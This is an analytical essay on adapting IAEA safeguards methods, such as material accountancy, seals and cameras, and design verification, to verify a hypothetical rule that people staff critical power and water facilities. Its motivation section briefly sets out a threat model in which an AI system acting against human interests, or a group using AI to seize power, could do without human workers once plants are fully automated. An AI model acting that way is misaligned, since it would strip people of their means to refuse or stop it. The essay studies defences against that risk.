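# Using IAEA safeguards methods to verify that people operate critical facilities

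## What IAEA safeguards check, and what a rule requiring human operators would need checked

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, verify that a state uses its nuclear material and facilities only as it has declared. IAEA inspectors made their first field inspection in 1962 and now work in most countries.

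Similar methods might help to verify a human-operation requirement, a rule that people must fill certain posts at critical facilities, such as power stations and waterworks, and must take certain control actions themselves instead of leaving them to software. If a group of states agreed to such a rule, an inspectorate would need to verify it. The states would have to report the sites it covers and open them to inspectors, which would make each site a declared facility. No treaty of this kind exists, so the staffing designs and worked figures that follow are a hypothetical analysis of how verification could work.

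### The legal basis

The IAEA's Statute, in force since July 1957, authorises the agency to set up and run safeguards, but only on projects that the agency assists and activities that states ask it to cover. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, created a wider obligation. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a device before 1967 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) (IAEA, 2022, *Safeguards Glossary*). Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, accepts safeguards on all its source and special fissionable material (broadly, uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all its peaceful activities.

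Article III also forbids any party to supply such material, or the equipment for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. A state that wants reactors and fuel from abroad therefore has a reason to let inspectors in. A rule requiring human operators has no similar incentive built in, so its drafters would have to find another one.

Each state negotiates its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA. According to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol, which widens what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. The nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer for inspection. They include the United States and China, where the leading AI developers work, so neither country has been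 subject to the compulsory, country-wide inspection that most states accept.

### From declaration to conclusion

Safeguards run in a cycle. The state first declares its opening inventory of nuclear material and the design of its facilities, then reports every import, export and change in stock. Inspectors visit and verify what they can by counting items, measuring material and checking that a facility matches its declared design. At headquarters, a group of analysts assigned to that state compares the declarations with the inspectors' findings and other sources. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* lists trade data, scientific literature, news reports, commercial satellite images and information from third parties among these sources. Each year the agency draws a conclusion about the state and uses the analysts' open questions to help plan the next year's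 inspections.

The cycle has to check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that the material listed is really there, and complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out. Until the 1990s inspectors checked almost only for correctness. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspections under special powers from the UN Security Council uncovered an extensive undeclared weapons programme in Iraq. In 1992 the IAEA's findings in North Korea did not match that country's declaration, and the agency concluded that the country was concealing plutonium. The IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards must also test completeness, and in 1997 it approved the model text of the Additional Protocol. A staffing rule would meet the same problem early on, because a plant company could keep an accurate register of the people in its declared control room while software in another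 building ran the plant.

Inspectors cannot check everything equally closely, so IAEA analysts identify the routes by which a state could obtain enough material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. They sort these routes into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term. The IAEA checks short routes, and routes that use the most sensitive material, more often and more intensively.

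The strongest conclusion the IAEA can draw about a state, called the broader conclusion, is that all of its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This requires the state to have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 2024, the IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 states. For 61 others, it could conclude only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. Ukraine received a conclusion for 2025 but not the broader one, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*. The IAEA cannot itself force a state to comply. When the evidence points to a breach, the Director General reports it to the Board, and the Board can refer the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

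### The main methods and the scale of the work

IAEA safeguards rely mainly on four methods. In *material accountancy*, the state keeps a ledger of opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock, and inspectors take their own measurements to check whether the material agrees with the ledger. *Containment and surveillance* uses seals, barriers and cameras to show whether anyone opened, moved or altered something between inspections. An intact seal on a container gives inspectors good reason to believe that the contents are the ones they measured last time. The aim is *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on an earlier verification without repeating it. If the record breaks, they may have to measure everything again.

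*Unattended monitoring* uses instruments that record at a site with no inspector present. It is called remote monitoring when the instruments send their data to the IAEA. Whitlock describes monitors and counters that track fuel through places inspectors cannot enter at CANDU reactors, a Canadian design that is refuelled while running. *Complementary access* is the IAEA's right under the Additional Protocol to visit, at short notice, places beyond those open to routine inspection. Inspectors use it to look for undeclared activities and to resolve inconsistencies in what a state has told them.

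According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 191 states in 2025. It also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images. Its inspectorate is small. The U.S. Department of Energy put it at about 270 inspectors around 2020, with about 148 million euros a year for verification.

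The reference plant for all the worked examples is an invented power station with five posts, staffed round the clock in three eight-hour shifts a day. It has 1,095 shifts a year. Three such plants would have 3,285, more than the number of field verifications the IAEA made worldwide in 2025. An inspectorate would not have enough inspectors to watch every shift in person, so verification would depend almost entirely on seals, cameras and records that work in their absence.

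### Why anyone would want such a rule

The case for limiting automation at critical facilities is that AI systems still depend on human workers. The systems need chips, the chips need electricity and cooling, and people still staff most of the plants that supply these things. Those people can refuse an order, work slowly or switch something off. An AI system acting against human interests would need their cooperation, and so would a small group trying to use AI to take power over everyone else. Fully automating the plants would remove that need. This could happen without any single decision, because each company would automate its plants for its own reasons and no one would be counting how many still needed workers.

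One advantage of this protection over most AI safety measures is that, to the extent that it works, it doesn't require anyone to know whether a given AI system is trustworthy. That is hard to know at present. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

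Human staff would give less protection than the simple version of the argument implies. Power station operators supply a grid, so cutting off a data centre might also cut off a hospital. They may not know what their electricity is used for. They can be deceived, bribed or threatened, and a data centre with its own automated generators would not need them. These objections leave only a narrower argument, for keeping people who understand the plant, have the power to stop it and would find out if they had reason to, across enough facilities that no one could easily do without them. A headcount would be a poor test of compliance because staff can be present without meeting any of these conditions.

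The main counterargument is that firms and states will automate anyway, because it is cheaper and faster. Filling the five posts at the reference plant around the clock takes 21 people working forty-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays, illness and training. Software does not need shifts, and it can respond to a grid fault before a person has finished reading the alarm. Some automation is used for safety, and a rule that removed it would make plants more dangerous. States also worry about falling behind one another. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Trump warned at the US-Chinese summit in November 2026 that regulation could hamper innovation.

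None of this shows that a human-operation requirement is a bad idea, but it affects how to verify one. Where automation saves a lot of money, the company running a plant has a strong motive to install it and keep a few people at the desks so that the plant looks human-operated. The inspectorate should expect that kind of cheating before any other.

### What governments have promised so far

Late in 2026 several governments said that people should stay in control of AI. On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes four guardrails that Burnham wants in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers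 should be open about risks and report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should have grounds for confidence that AI does good. The third is the closest to inspection, but it covers AI developers, not the operation of power stations. The same announcement promises tougher cybersecurity rules for health, energy and water services, including a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Those rules cover attacks on a plant but do not specify who or what runs it.

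Eleven days earlier, Presidents Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen. According to China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to ensure AI always remains under human control. The American account is more specific and much narrower. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

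So there is some political support for the principle, but none of these statements specifies which civilian posts people must fill or how to verify staffing.

Researchers have done more on verification, but their work on checking international AI agreements deals mostly with chips, data centres, training runs and the resulting models, and rarely with the staffing of control rooms. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), for example, proposes that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors can later test whether a developer kept to agreed limits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. The emphasis makes sense because advanced chips, like nuclear material, are physical objects that inspectors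 can count and that few factories make.

### What persists and what does not

Nuclear material stays where it is until someone moves it, and it gives off radiation that instruments can measure. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. If inspectors miss a measurement in January, they can usually make it in March, and if someone has taken material out in the meantime, they will find less than the records show.

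An inspector who visits a control room can see who is at the desks, but cannot determine whether anyone was watching the screens the night before unless a device recorded it at the time. The plant company can also leave the posts empty for a month and fill them on the morning of a visit, which is much easier than putting plutonium back after turning it into a weapon.

Operators' authority is even harder to verify. A recording may prove that a control-room operator sat at the controls for eight hours and pressed the button each time the plant changed its output, but not whether she weighed each change or approved whatever the software proposed, or what would have happened to her if she had refused. An inspectorate would have to produce its evidence during the shift, with equipment that the plant company cannot alter, and would also need a separate test of whether the people in the control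 room could run the plant against the software's advice.

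## Turning the rule into quantities that inspectors can test

A state's promise not to divert nuclear material does not specify an amount or a date. The IAEA therefore had to decide how much missing material its inspectors must be able to detect, how soon, and with what probability. Drafters of a human-operation requirement would first have to define a violation, then make the same three decisions about staffing.

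### How the IAEA made "no diversion" testable

The unit of amount is the *significant quantity*, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is larger than the amount in a finished bomb because it allows for material lost in processing and manufacture.

The agency estimates a *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into metal bomb components. It cautiously assumes that the state already has the necessary plants, has rehearsed the process with dummy components, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts. The agency considered these times when it set its timeliness goals, the periods within which inspectors should detect a diversion.

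| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

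The goal for metal is about three times its conversion time, so a state could finish its components before inspectors were due to notice the loss. The IAEA's 2022 glossary keeps the conversion times, but its entry on timeliness no longer sets the goals in the last column. Analysts now estimate how long they have to detect each step a state might take, and plan visits around that. An earlier edition of the glossary allowed longer detection times in states where the agency had found no sign of undeclared material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the American non-proliferation research group NPEC, quotes that edition.

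The agency's usual verification levels are a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of picking at least one false item. A standard sampling formula converts the chosen level into a number of items to check. The inspector must also recognise the false item when she examines it, so the real chance of detection can be lower.

Each route to a weapon that the agency's analysts identify has several steps. On one route, a state diverts spent fuel from a declared store, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at a hidden site. The analysis considers what is technically possible, not whether the state intends to do it. It covers both *abrupt diversion*, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, and *protracted diversion*, in which it takes small amounts that add up over an accounting period. Frequent checks are meant to catch abrupt diversion, and periodically balancing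 the nuclear material accounts is meant to catch protracted diversion.

### Choosing the violation

The same exercise for the reference plant starts with a company that wants the savings from automation while appearing to comply. It could leave posts empty at night and falsify the roster, or keep people at consoles that no longer control anything. It could also run the plant from an office in another city, or with software on a distant server, and leave the declared control room functional but unused.

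Many of the concealment methods that the IAEA lists for nuclear material have close equivalents at facilities that people are supposed to operate. A company might seat people at disconnected consoles, much as a state might replace diverted fuel with dummy assemblies. It might also bus in licensed staff from a neighbouring plant during an inspection, as a state might borrow material from another facility. Both can falsify their records.

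In the design proposed here, a shift is *unstaffed* if any of the five posts lacks a licensed person with working controls for more than 15 minutes in total, or if commands reach the plant from anywhere other than a declared control point. The definition requires working controls because a company could otherwise seat licensed people at disconnected consoles. The 15 minutes allow for handovers and short absences. A company that used all of this time in every shift would leave a post empty for about 274 hours a year, or 34 full shifts. With a 30-minute tolerance, the total would be 68 shifts.

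How soon a company reaches the threshold also depends on whether inspectors count posts or shifts. Counting each post separately would give 5,475 post-shifts a year and a 5% threshold of 274, so a company could leave one post empty for three months before reaching it. If one empty post makes the whole shift unstaffed, the threshold is 55 shifts, and the same company reaches it on the nineteenth day.

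### Choosing how many shifts matter, and how soon

A significant quantity is defined in relation to a bomb, which is outside the accounts. The nearest equivalent for staffing is the amount of live practice a plant company would need before it trusted its software enough to let the operators go. If inspectors are as cautious as the IAEA, they will assume that the company has already installed the software and tested it on a simulator, but still has to see whether it can run the real plant.

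A threshold of 5% of the year's 1,095 shifts is 55 shifts. If the software ran 55 shifts without a failure, the company could be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 5.3% of shifts, since software with that failure rate would still have a 5% chance of completing all 55 without a failure (0.947⁵⁵ ≈ 0.05). A failure rate of 5.3% means about one failure every six days, and few companies would dismiss their operators on that evidence. To show with the same confidence that the software fails less than once a year, the company would need about 3,280 shifts without a failure, or three years of running. These calculations assume that all shifts are alike. Performance on a quiet spring night is weak evidence of performance in a winter storm, so the real learning period would probably be longer.

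A large company could stay below the threshold of 55 unstaffed shifts at any one plant by spreading its practice across plants. If it ran 54 unstaffed shifts at each of 61 such plants, it would get all the experience it needed in one year. The inspectorate would have to add up the shifts across a company's plants, and preferably across the state.

A more serious difficulty is that software can learn while the operators are still there. It could propose every action for a year, with people approving each one, and give the company evidence from 1,095 shifts, all of them staffed. The company's conversion time would then be close to zero. Inspectors could not detect this by counting, and banning advisory software would take away tools that can make plants safer.

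The timeliness goal therefore needs a second basis, which is how long displaced operators remain able to return. Under existing US rules (10 CFR 55.53), reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts, or five twelve-hour ones, in each calendar quarter to keep their licences active. If inspectors noticed within a month that a company had emptied its control room, most of the former staff would still be qualified and could return. One month is therefore a reasonable goal for detecting a complete withdrawal of staff, while the annual count would catch a company that emptied a few shifts at a time. Missing the deadline would also do less damage than in the nuclear case, because a company can rehire operators, though this becomes harder each month.

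The IAEA's highest common detection probability, 90%, is a sensible starting point. That figure would mean much less for staffed consoles that control nothing than for unstaffed ones, because an inspector could check the right shift and see nothing wrong.

### Existing staffing rules in the United States

American nuclear law already has a staffing duty that an inspector can check by counting. In 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, began requiring a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators on shift at all times. The rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), lists the minimums in a table. NRC guidance traces these numbers to several studies by the commission, the industry and others. A single-reactor site needs two senior operators and two operators on each shift while the reactor is running. A senior operator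 must be in the control room, and another licensed person must be at the controls. Companies can apply for exemptions, a process that NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* covers.

Newer rules replace the table with a plan for each plant. In March, the NRC (2026) announced Part 53, its first new framework for licensing reactors in decades, which took effect on 29 April. A summary from the American Nuclear Society (ANS) lists reduced staffing requirements among the framework's features. One section of Part 53, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (eCFR), requires each applicant to submit a staffing plan for the NRC's approval. A company whose plant depends on operators to deal with accidents must show by analysis that the proposed numbers are sufficient. If the design can cope without them, the company needs only enough licensed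 people to monitor the reactors continuously and ensure that someone is always responsible.

Once the NRC has approved a staffing plan, the company must maintain the staffing level in it. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, the company must also keep unlicensed people from manipulating the controls, with limited exceptions. The same section allows considerable automation. For example, when a reactor adjusts its output to follow demand, an automated control system can be responsible for refusing demands that would endanger the plant, without a person involved.

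The NRC has since proposed going further. On 1 May it published a draft rule known as Part 57, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), in the Federal Register. According to the NRC, the rule would let applicants design small reactors for off-site or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reported that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reported that a separate proposal in September would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff at both existing and new plants. Neither proposal seems to have become final by late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (Hale, 2026) describes a narrower rule, on the use of government test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order behind this overhaul.

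The United States is relaxing its staffing rules for reasons that make sense within nuclear safety. The NRC requires operators because they help keep a reactor safe, so it can require fewer when a design is safe without them. A human-operation requirement has a different rationale and would apply even to a plant that software could run safely. If a treaty only obliged companies to keep the staffing their national regulator had approved, a state could reduce its international obligation by changing its own law. The treaty itself would have to set the number of posts and require the other parties' consent to lower it.

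### What the state would declare

Part 53 is still a useful model for the paperwork. It requires applicants to describe the roles of people and automation and to assign each safety function to human action, automation or a design feature. The declaration for the reference plant could take the same approach and list the five posts and their duties, the shift times, the licensed people who may fill each post, every control point, and the functions that software may perform without a person.

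The list of people would help anyone who wanted to bribe or threaten a power station's staff. The copy sent abroad could therefore show only licence numbers, and the plant could keep the names on site for inspectors to see.

The list of automatic functions would probably take longest to negotiate. It should include emergency shutdown, because people are too slow, and the regulation of turbine speed. People would keep the decisions to start the plant, change its output target, disable a protection system or restart after an emergency shutdown. Routine adjustment of output falls between these two groups, so the declaration needs a numerical limit on how far software may change it. An operator who sets the output target still decides roughly how much electricity the plant produces if software may correct output by 5% either side of that target, but she decides very little if it may move output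 anywhere between 30% and 100%.

### Checking that the plant matches the declaration

In nuclear safeguards, inspectors check a facility's layout through *design information verification*. The state fills in a questionnaire describing the building, its equipment and how material moves through it. It must send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build, and an update whenever it plans a relevant change. IAEA analysts use the answers to list the essential equipment, meaning the items that affect what the facility can do and whether it can run. Inspectors then visit to confirm that the facility matches what the state declared. They return periodically and keep the right to do so until they have verified that the facility is decommissioned.

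For the reference plant, the essential equipment would be anything that can send a command to a valve, a circuit breaker or the turbine. That includes control room consoles, local panels beside the machinery, engineers' workstations and any connection through which a supplier can reach the plant from outside. Inspectors would trace the cables, ideally during construction while the walls were still open. They would then operate each declared control and watch the equipment respond. To look for undeclared controls, they would disconnect all the declared ones while the plant was shut down for maintenance and check whether anything could still move a valve.

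Without this step, inspectors would not know which rooms to watch, and a camera pointed at the wrong console would keep showing a fully staffed plant whether or not people were operating it. But the results would go out of date much faster than they do at a nuclear facility. Moving a pipe or a shielded wall takes construction work that a later inspection can find. A company can create a new control point in minutes, without moving a cable, by opening a firewall port or giving a supplier's maintenance account write access. Inspectors would therefore have to check the network settings far more often than the building.

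### A sample obligation

For the reference plant, the rule might read as follows:

> The plant company shall fill all five declared posts at the site in every shift. A person fills a post only while she holds the required licence, is at the declared control point, and can carry out, refuse or stop every action that the declaration assigns to that post. Software shall perform only the automatic functions listed in the declaration. A shift is unstaffed if any post is vacant for more than 15 minutes in total, if software performs a function not on the list, or if a command reaches the plant from anywhere other than a declared control point. A shift that staff cut short in an emergency does not count as unstaffed if the senior control-room operator on duty approved their departure and the plant company reported it within 24 hours. The inspectorate shall plan its work to have at least a 90% chance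 of detecting 55 or more unstaffed shifts (5% of 1,095) in any twelve months, and shall aim to detect a complete withdrawal of staff within one month. These figures guide inspection and do not permit any unstaffed shift.

The last sentence follows nuclear practice, in which a state that diverts 7 kg of plutonium has broken its agreement even though the amount is below a significant quantity. The period is "any twelve months" because, if it were a calendar year, a company could leave the last 54 shifts of December and the first 54 of January unstaffed, and so run the plant without staff for 36 days in a row. The emergency exception is based on Part 53, which lets a company depart from its licence conditions when public safety immediately requires it, but only if a suitably licensed person approves first.

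### Whether control can have a threshold

Inspectors cannot measure people's control of a facility the way they can weigh plutonium. A critic could fairly object that "55 unstaffed shifts" makes an imprecise idea look precise. Nothing in particular happens at the fifty-fifth shift, and the calculations of learning time would support 40 or 80 almost as well.

The same is partly true of the IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and a skilled designer can build one with less. The IAEA calls 8 kg approximate and applies it to experienced and inexperienced states alike. Governments accepted it as a convention because inspectors needed a number to plan with, and they could adopt a staffing threshold in the same way.

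This answers the complaint about the number but not the complaint about what is being counted. Inspectors who disagree about whether 8 kg is the right limit can still weigh the same container and get the same reading, but those watching an operator approve her software's two-hundredth suggestion of the night may disagree about whether she is controlling the plant. The sample obligation can quantify the parts they would agree on: whether someone was there, whether she held a licence, whether her controls worked and whether commands came from anywhere else. It also requires that she be able to refuse, but inspectors cannot verify that by counting shifts.

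## Keeping and checking accounts of operators and their hours

The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes material accountancy, the checking of ledgers against measured stock, as the agency's basic verification measure, with seals and cameras in support. An inspectorate could keep similar accounts for a staffing rule, recording hours at a post instead of kilograms of nuclear material.

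### How the nuclear accounts work

The IAEA uses design information to divide each facility into *material balance areas*. An area may be a whole reactor or one part of a larger plant, as long as the plant company can measure everything that crosses the boundary and take stock of what is inside. The company measures material at *key measurement points*. At a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, one of these is the tank that receives the dissolved fuel.

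For each area, the company keeps a ledger and the shipping papers, weighings and laboratory results behind each entry. Usually once a year, it takes a *physical inventory*, listing and measuring everything on hand, and inspectors check the list then or soon afterwards. The state must send the IAEA the itemised list and the resulting balance within 30 days. The state reports receipts, shipments and other changes within 30 days of the end of the month they happen, so the agency might not learn about a 1 January shipment until early March. That is too slow to meet the goal of detecting missing plutonium within one month. Some companies therefore also post operating data, often daily, to a secure electronic mailbox, which the IAEA typically uses for short-notice inspections.

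Accounts are simplest where the material comes in separate items. At most reactors the fuel is in assemblies that nobody opens, so inspectors can count them, read their identification numbers and check that they give off the expected radiation. The books and the count should agree exactly, and any difference points to a mistake or wrongdoing. Reprocessing and fuel fabrication plants handle material in bulk, as liquids and powders that flow through pipes and stick to equipment, so inspectors have to weigh and analyse it. They expect some difference from the books even when the company is honest.

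The method of checking depends on how much might be missing from each item. Inspectors count the items and quickly check their radiation to find missing items or empty containers. To find partly emptied containers, they weigh them and measure their radiation, which is accurate to within a few per cent. If someone has taken a little from many containers, only laboratory analysis of samples, typically accurate to better than 1%, is likely to show it.

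### What measurement error can hide

At the end of each accounting period the company calculates its material unaccounted for:

> MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finishes with 560 kg. Its MUF is 40 kg, or five significant quantities. Whether that is alarming depends on how well the plant can measure. Each of the four terms has its own error and, if the errors are independent, their variances add:

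> σ²(MUF) = σ²(opening stock) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing stock)

The square root of this sum is the standard deviation of MUF, roughly the discrepancy that measurement error alone tends to produce. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects this standard deviation to be about 1% of throughput. For a throughput of 8,000 kg a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so measurement error alone could easily produce a MUF of 40 kg.

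Inspectors have to choose the MUF at which they raise an alarm. If they set it at 1.645 standard deviations of 80 kg each, or 132 kg, there will be a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is missing. If exactly 132 kg were missing, measurement error would push the result below the alarm level half the time. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore 3.29 × 80 kg, or about 263 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. A loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, only slightly more often than no loss.

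*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the same formula and cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT. Miller also assumed an uncertainty of 1%, and calculated 246 kg for Rokkasho, a large Japanese reprocessing plant.

Inspectors could lower the alarm level, but they would have to investigate more honest plants. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) warns that frequent false alarms interrupt production and may lead staff to ignore the alarms or switch the detection system off. The IAEA generally sets its false-alarm rate even lower, at around 1%, which would raise the smallest reliably detectable loss in this example to about 318 kg.

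Closing the books more often helps in principle. A week's throughput at the same plant is 154 kg, and 3.29 times 1% of that is about 5 kg, less than a significant quantity. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so companies that keep near-real-time accounts have to estimate what is in the pipes and tanks while the plant is running. Frey, Bakel and colleagues, in *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, found that even the most optimistic versions of this method have a low probability of detecting an 8 kg loss at a plant like Rokkasho. Someone who removed 154 g a week would also stay far below the weekly alarm level and have 8 kg after a year.

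A state could exploit this uncertainty by removing plutonium, correcting its books to match and letting the loss appear as material unaccounted for (MUF). If the MUF then looked too large, the state could reduce it by overstating how much plutonium had gone into waste, unless inspectors checked the waste. The state could also leave its books unchanged, so that they listed more plutonium than the containers held. Inspectors would then discover the loss only if they measured the containers from which plutonium had been taken.

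Accountancy finds real losses, though sometimes late. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken feed pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety instruments that should have revealed the leak were malfunctioning. The plant's accounting staff gave the first warning in March 2005, when they noticed that the measurements no longer matched. By then, according to Lyman, the pipe had been leaking for eight months.

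### The discrepancy at Tokai

On 28 January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. The shortfall equalled about 25 significant quantities. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported that officials denied anyone had illicitly removed plutonium.

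Strictly, this figure was a running total of *shipper/receiver differences*, not MUF. Power companies had calculated how much plutonium their spent fuel should contain, and the plant measured less after dissolving it. Some of the 206 kg may never have existed, because the reactor calculations also have errors.

Japanese officials, the plant company and the IAEA investigated together, and by April they had explained 147 kg. The science ministry published the breakdown in MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003):

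| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Went into liquid-waste tanks without passing through the input measuring tank | 106 kg |
| Decayed radioactively before the plant measured it | 29 kg |
| Stuck to discarded pieces of fuel cladding | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The ministry attributed the remaining 59 kg to errors in measurement and calculation, and the IAEA confirmed the revised figures. The plant had by then processed 6.9 tonnes of plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). An error of 59 kg, about 0.9% of that total, is plausible for a plant of that size, but it is also more than seven significant quantities.

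Lyman questioned how anyone could have derived such precise figures, because plutonium in waste and cladding is hard to measure. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 25% in accounts of stored waste, or about 26 kg for 106 kg, so the accounts alone could not have ruled out a diversion. According to the ministry, the IAEA's confidence also rested on seals and cameras, inspections, and its wider access under the Additional Protocol.

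The investigation was also slow. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency and Japan agreed in 1996 to sample the waste tanks, and that by 1998 the samples had shown differences from the company's declarations. The corrected accounts came five years later, and the ministry regretted the delay. Investigators could still settle much of the question by measuring the tanks again, but no inspectorate could check a five-year-old roster that way.

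### A ledger of post-hours

The reference plant has to fill five posts for 8,760 hours a year, which makes 43,800 post-hours. A full-time employee on a forty-hour week is paid for 2,080 hours, but holidays, illness and training might take 380 of those. That leaves 1,700 hours at a post, so the plant needs about 26 people. The inspectorate could check this with an equation much like the one for MUF:

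> Unsupported hours = post-hours required − (hours paid + hours borrowed from other plants − hours lent − leave, illness and training)

With 26 people and no borrowing, the staff can supply 44,200 hours, 400 more than the plant needs. If the company declares only 18 people, they can supply 30,600 hours, which leaves 13,200 of the required hours unsupported. That equals leaving all five posts empty for 330 shifts, six times the threshold of 55 in the sample obligation. If the company instead spread the vacancies as evenly as possible, it would have 1,650 of them over 1,095 shifts, so every shift would have at least one empty post.

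The company might reply that its staff work overtime. Each of the 18 would have to spend 2,433 hours a year at a post, which is 47 hours a week with no holidays, or 53 with six weeks off. That is suspicious but possible. At American nuclear plants, 10 CFR 26.205 allows control-room operators to average up to 54 hours a week. The European Union's Working Time Directive limits the average to 48 hours and guarantees four weeks' leave, which allows at most 2,304 hours a year, unless workers agree to more in a country that permits it. If a company declares 18 people, inspectors should therefore ask for proof of the overtime, about 733 extra hours a year for each person. With 12 people, each would need to spend 70 hours at a post every week of the year, and inspectors could reject the roster without visiting the plant.

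Annual totals would catch only a large shortage of staff, because inspectors would have to estimate how many hours people really spend at their posts. A standard deviation of 3% in that estimate would be about 1,314 post-hours for the whole plant. With the same factor of 3.29, the smallest shortage inspectors could reliably detect would be about 4,320 post-hours, equivalent to 108 shifts with nobody there or 540 with one post empty. A company with 26 employees could leave one post empty in 55 shifts and be short by only 440 hours, about 1% of the total.

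### Matching each shift with other records

The inspectorate could get a more precise result by treating staffing as a set of items. Each entry would record one person at one post for one shift, with the person's licence number, and the plant would have 5,475 entries a year. Inspectors would check whether a listed person was present, as they do with fuel assemblies, and would not need to estimate averages. The company would send the roster to an electronic mailbox before each shift and report any substitution as it happened, so that it could not rewrite the roster after learning which shifts inspectors had checked.

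*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a similar itemised list of the hardware in AI data centres, from chips to cooling systems. Krawec considers this hard to achieve for now because no central body has the power to demand one. A staffing ledger would face the same obstacle until states created an inspectorate.

Inspectors would then match the entries with records that other people keep for other purposes.

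| Record | What it could expose | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Too few paid hours, or no overtime where the roster requires it | Pay people who do other work |
| Social insurance and tax | Invented employees, or people who have left | Employ staff through a contractor, or get the state's help |
| Operator licences | Expired licences, or one person on two rosters | Roster licensed people who never take the controls |
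| Training and simulator sessions | Someone in a classroom and at a post at the same time | Sign off sessions that never took place |
| Radiation dose, at nuclear plants | Inspection rounds that nobody walked | Give the badge to someone else |
| Gates and doors | Operators who never entered the site | Lend out passes or alter the log |

The dose records would help least in the control room, where staff receive very little radiation. Licence records would be more useful if inspectors compared them across every plant in a state. The IAEA already matches each shipment of nuclear material with a receipt elsewhere, and the inspectorate could do the same with operators whom one plant lends to another. Otherwise two companies could both count the same person.

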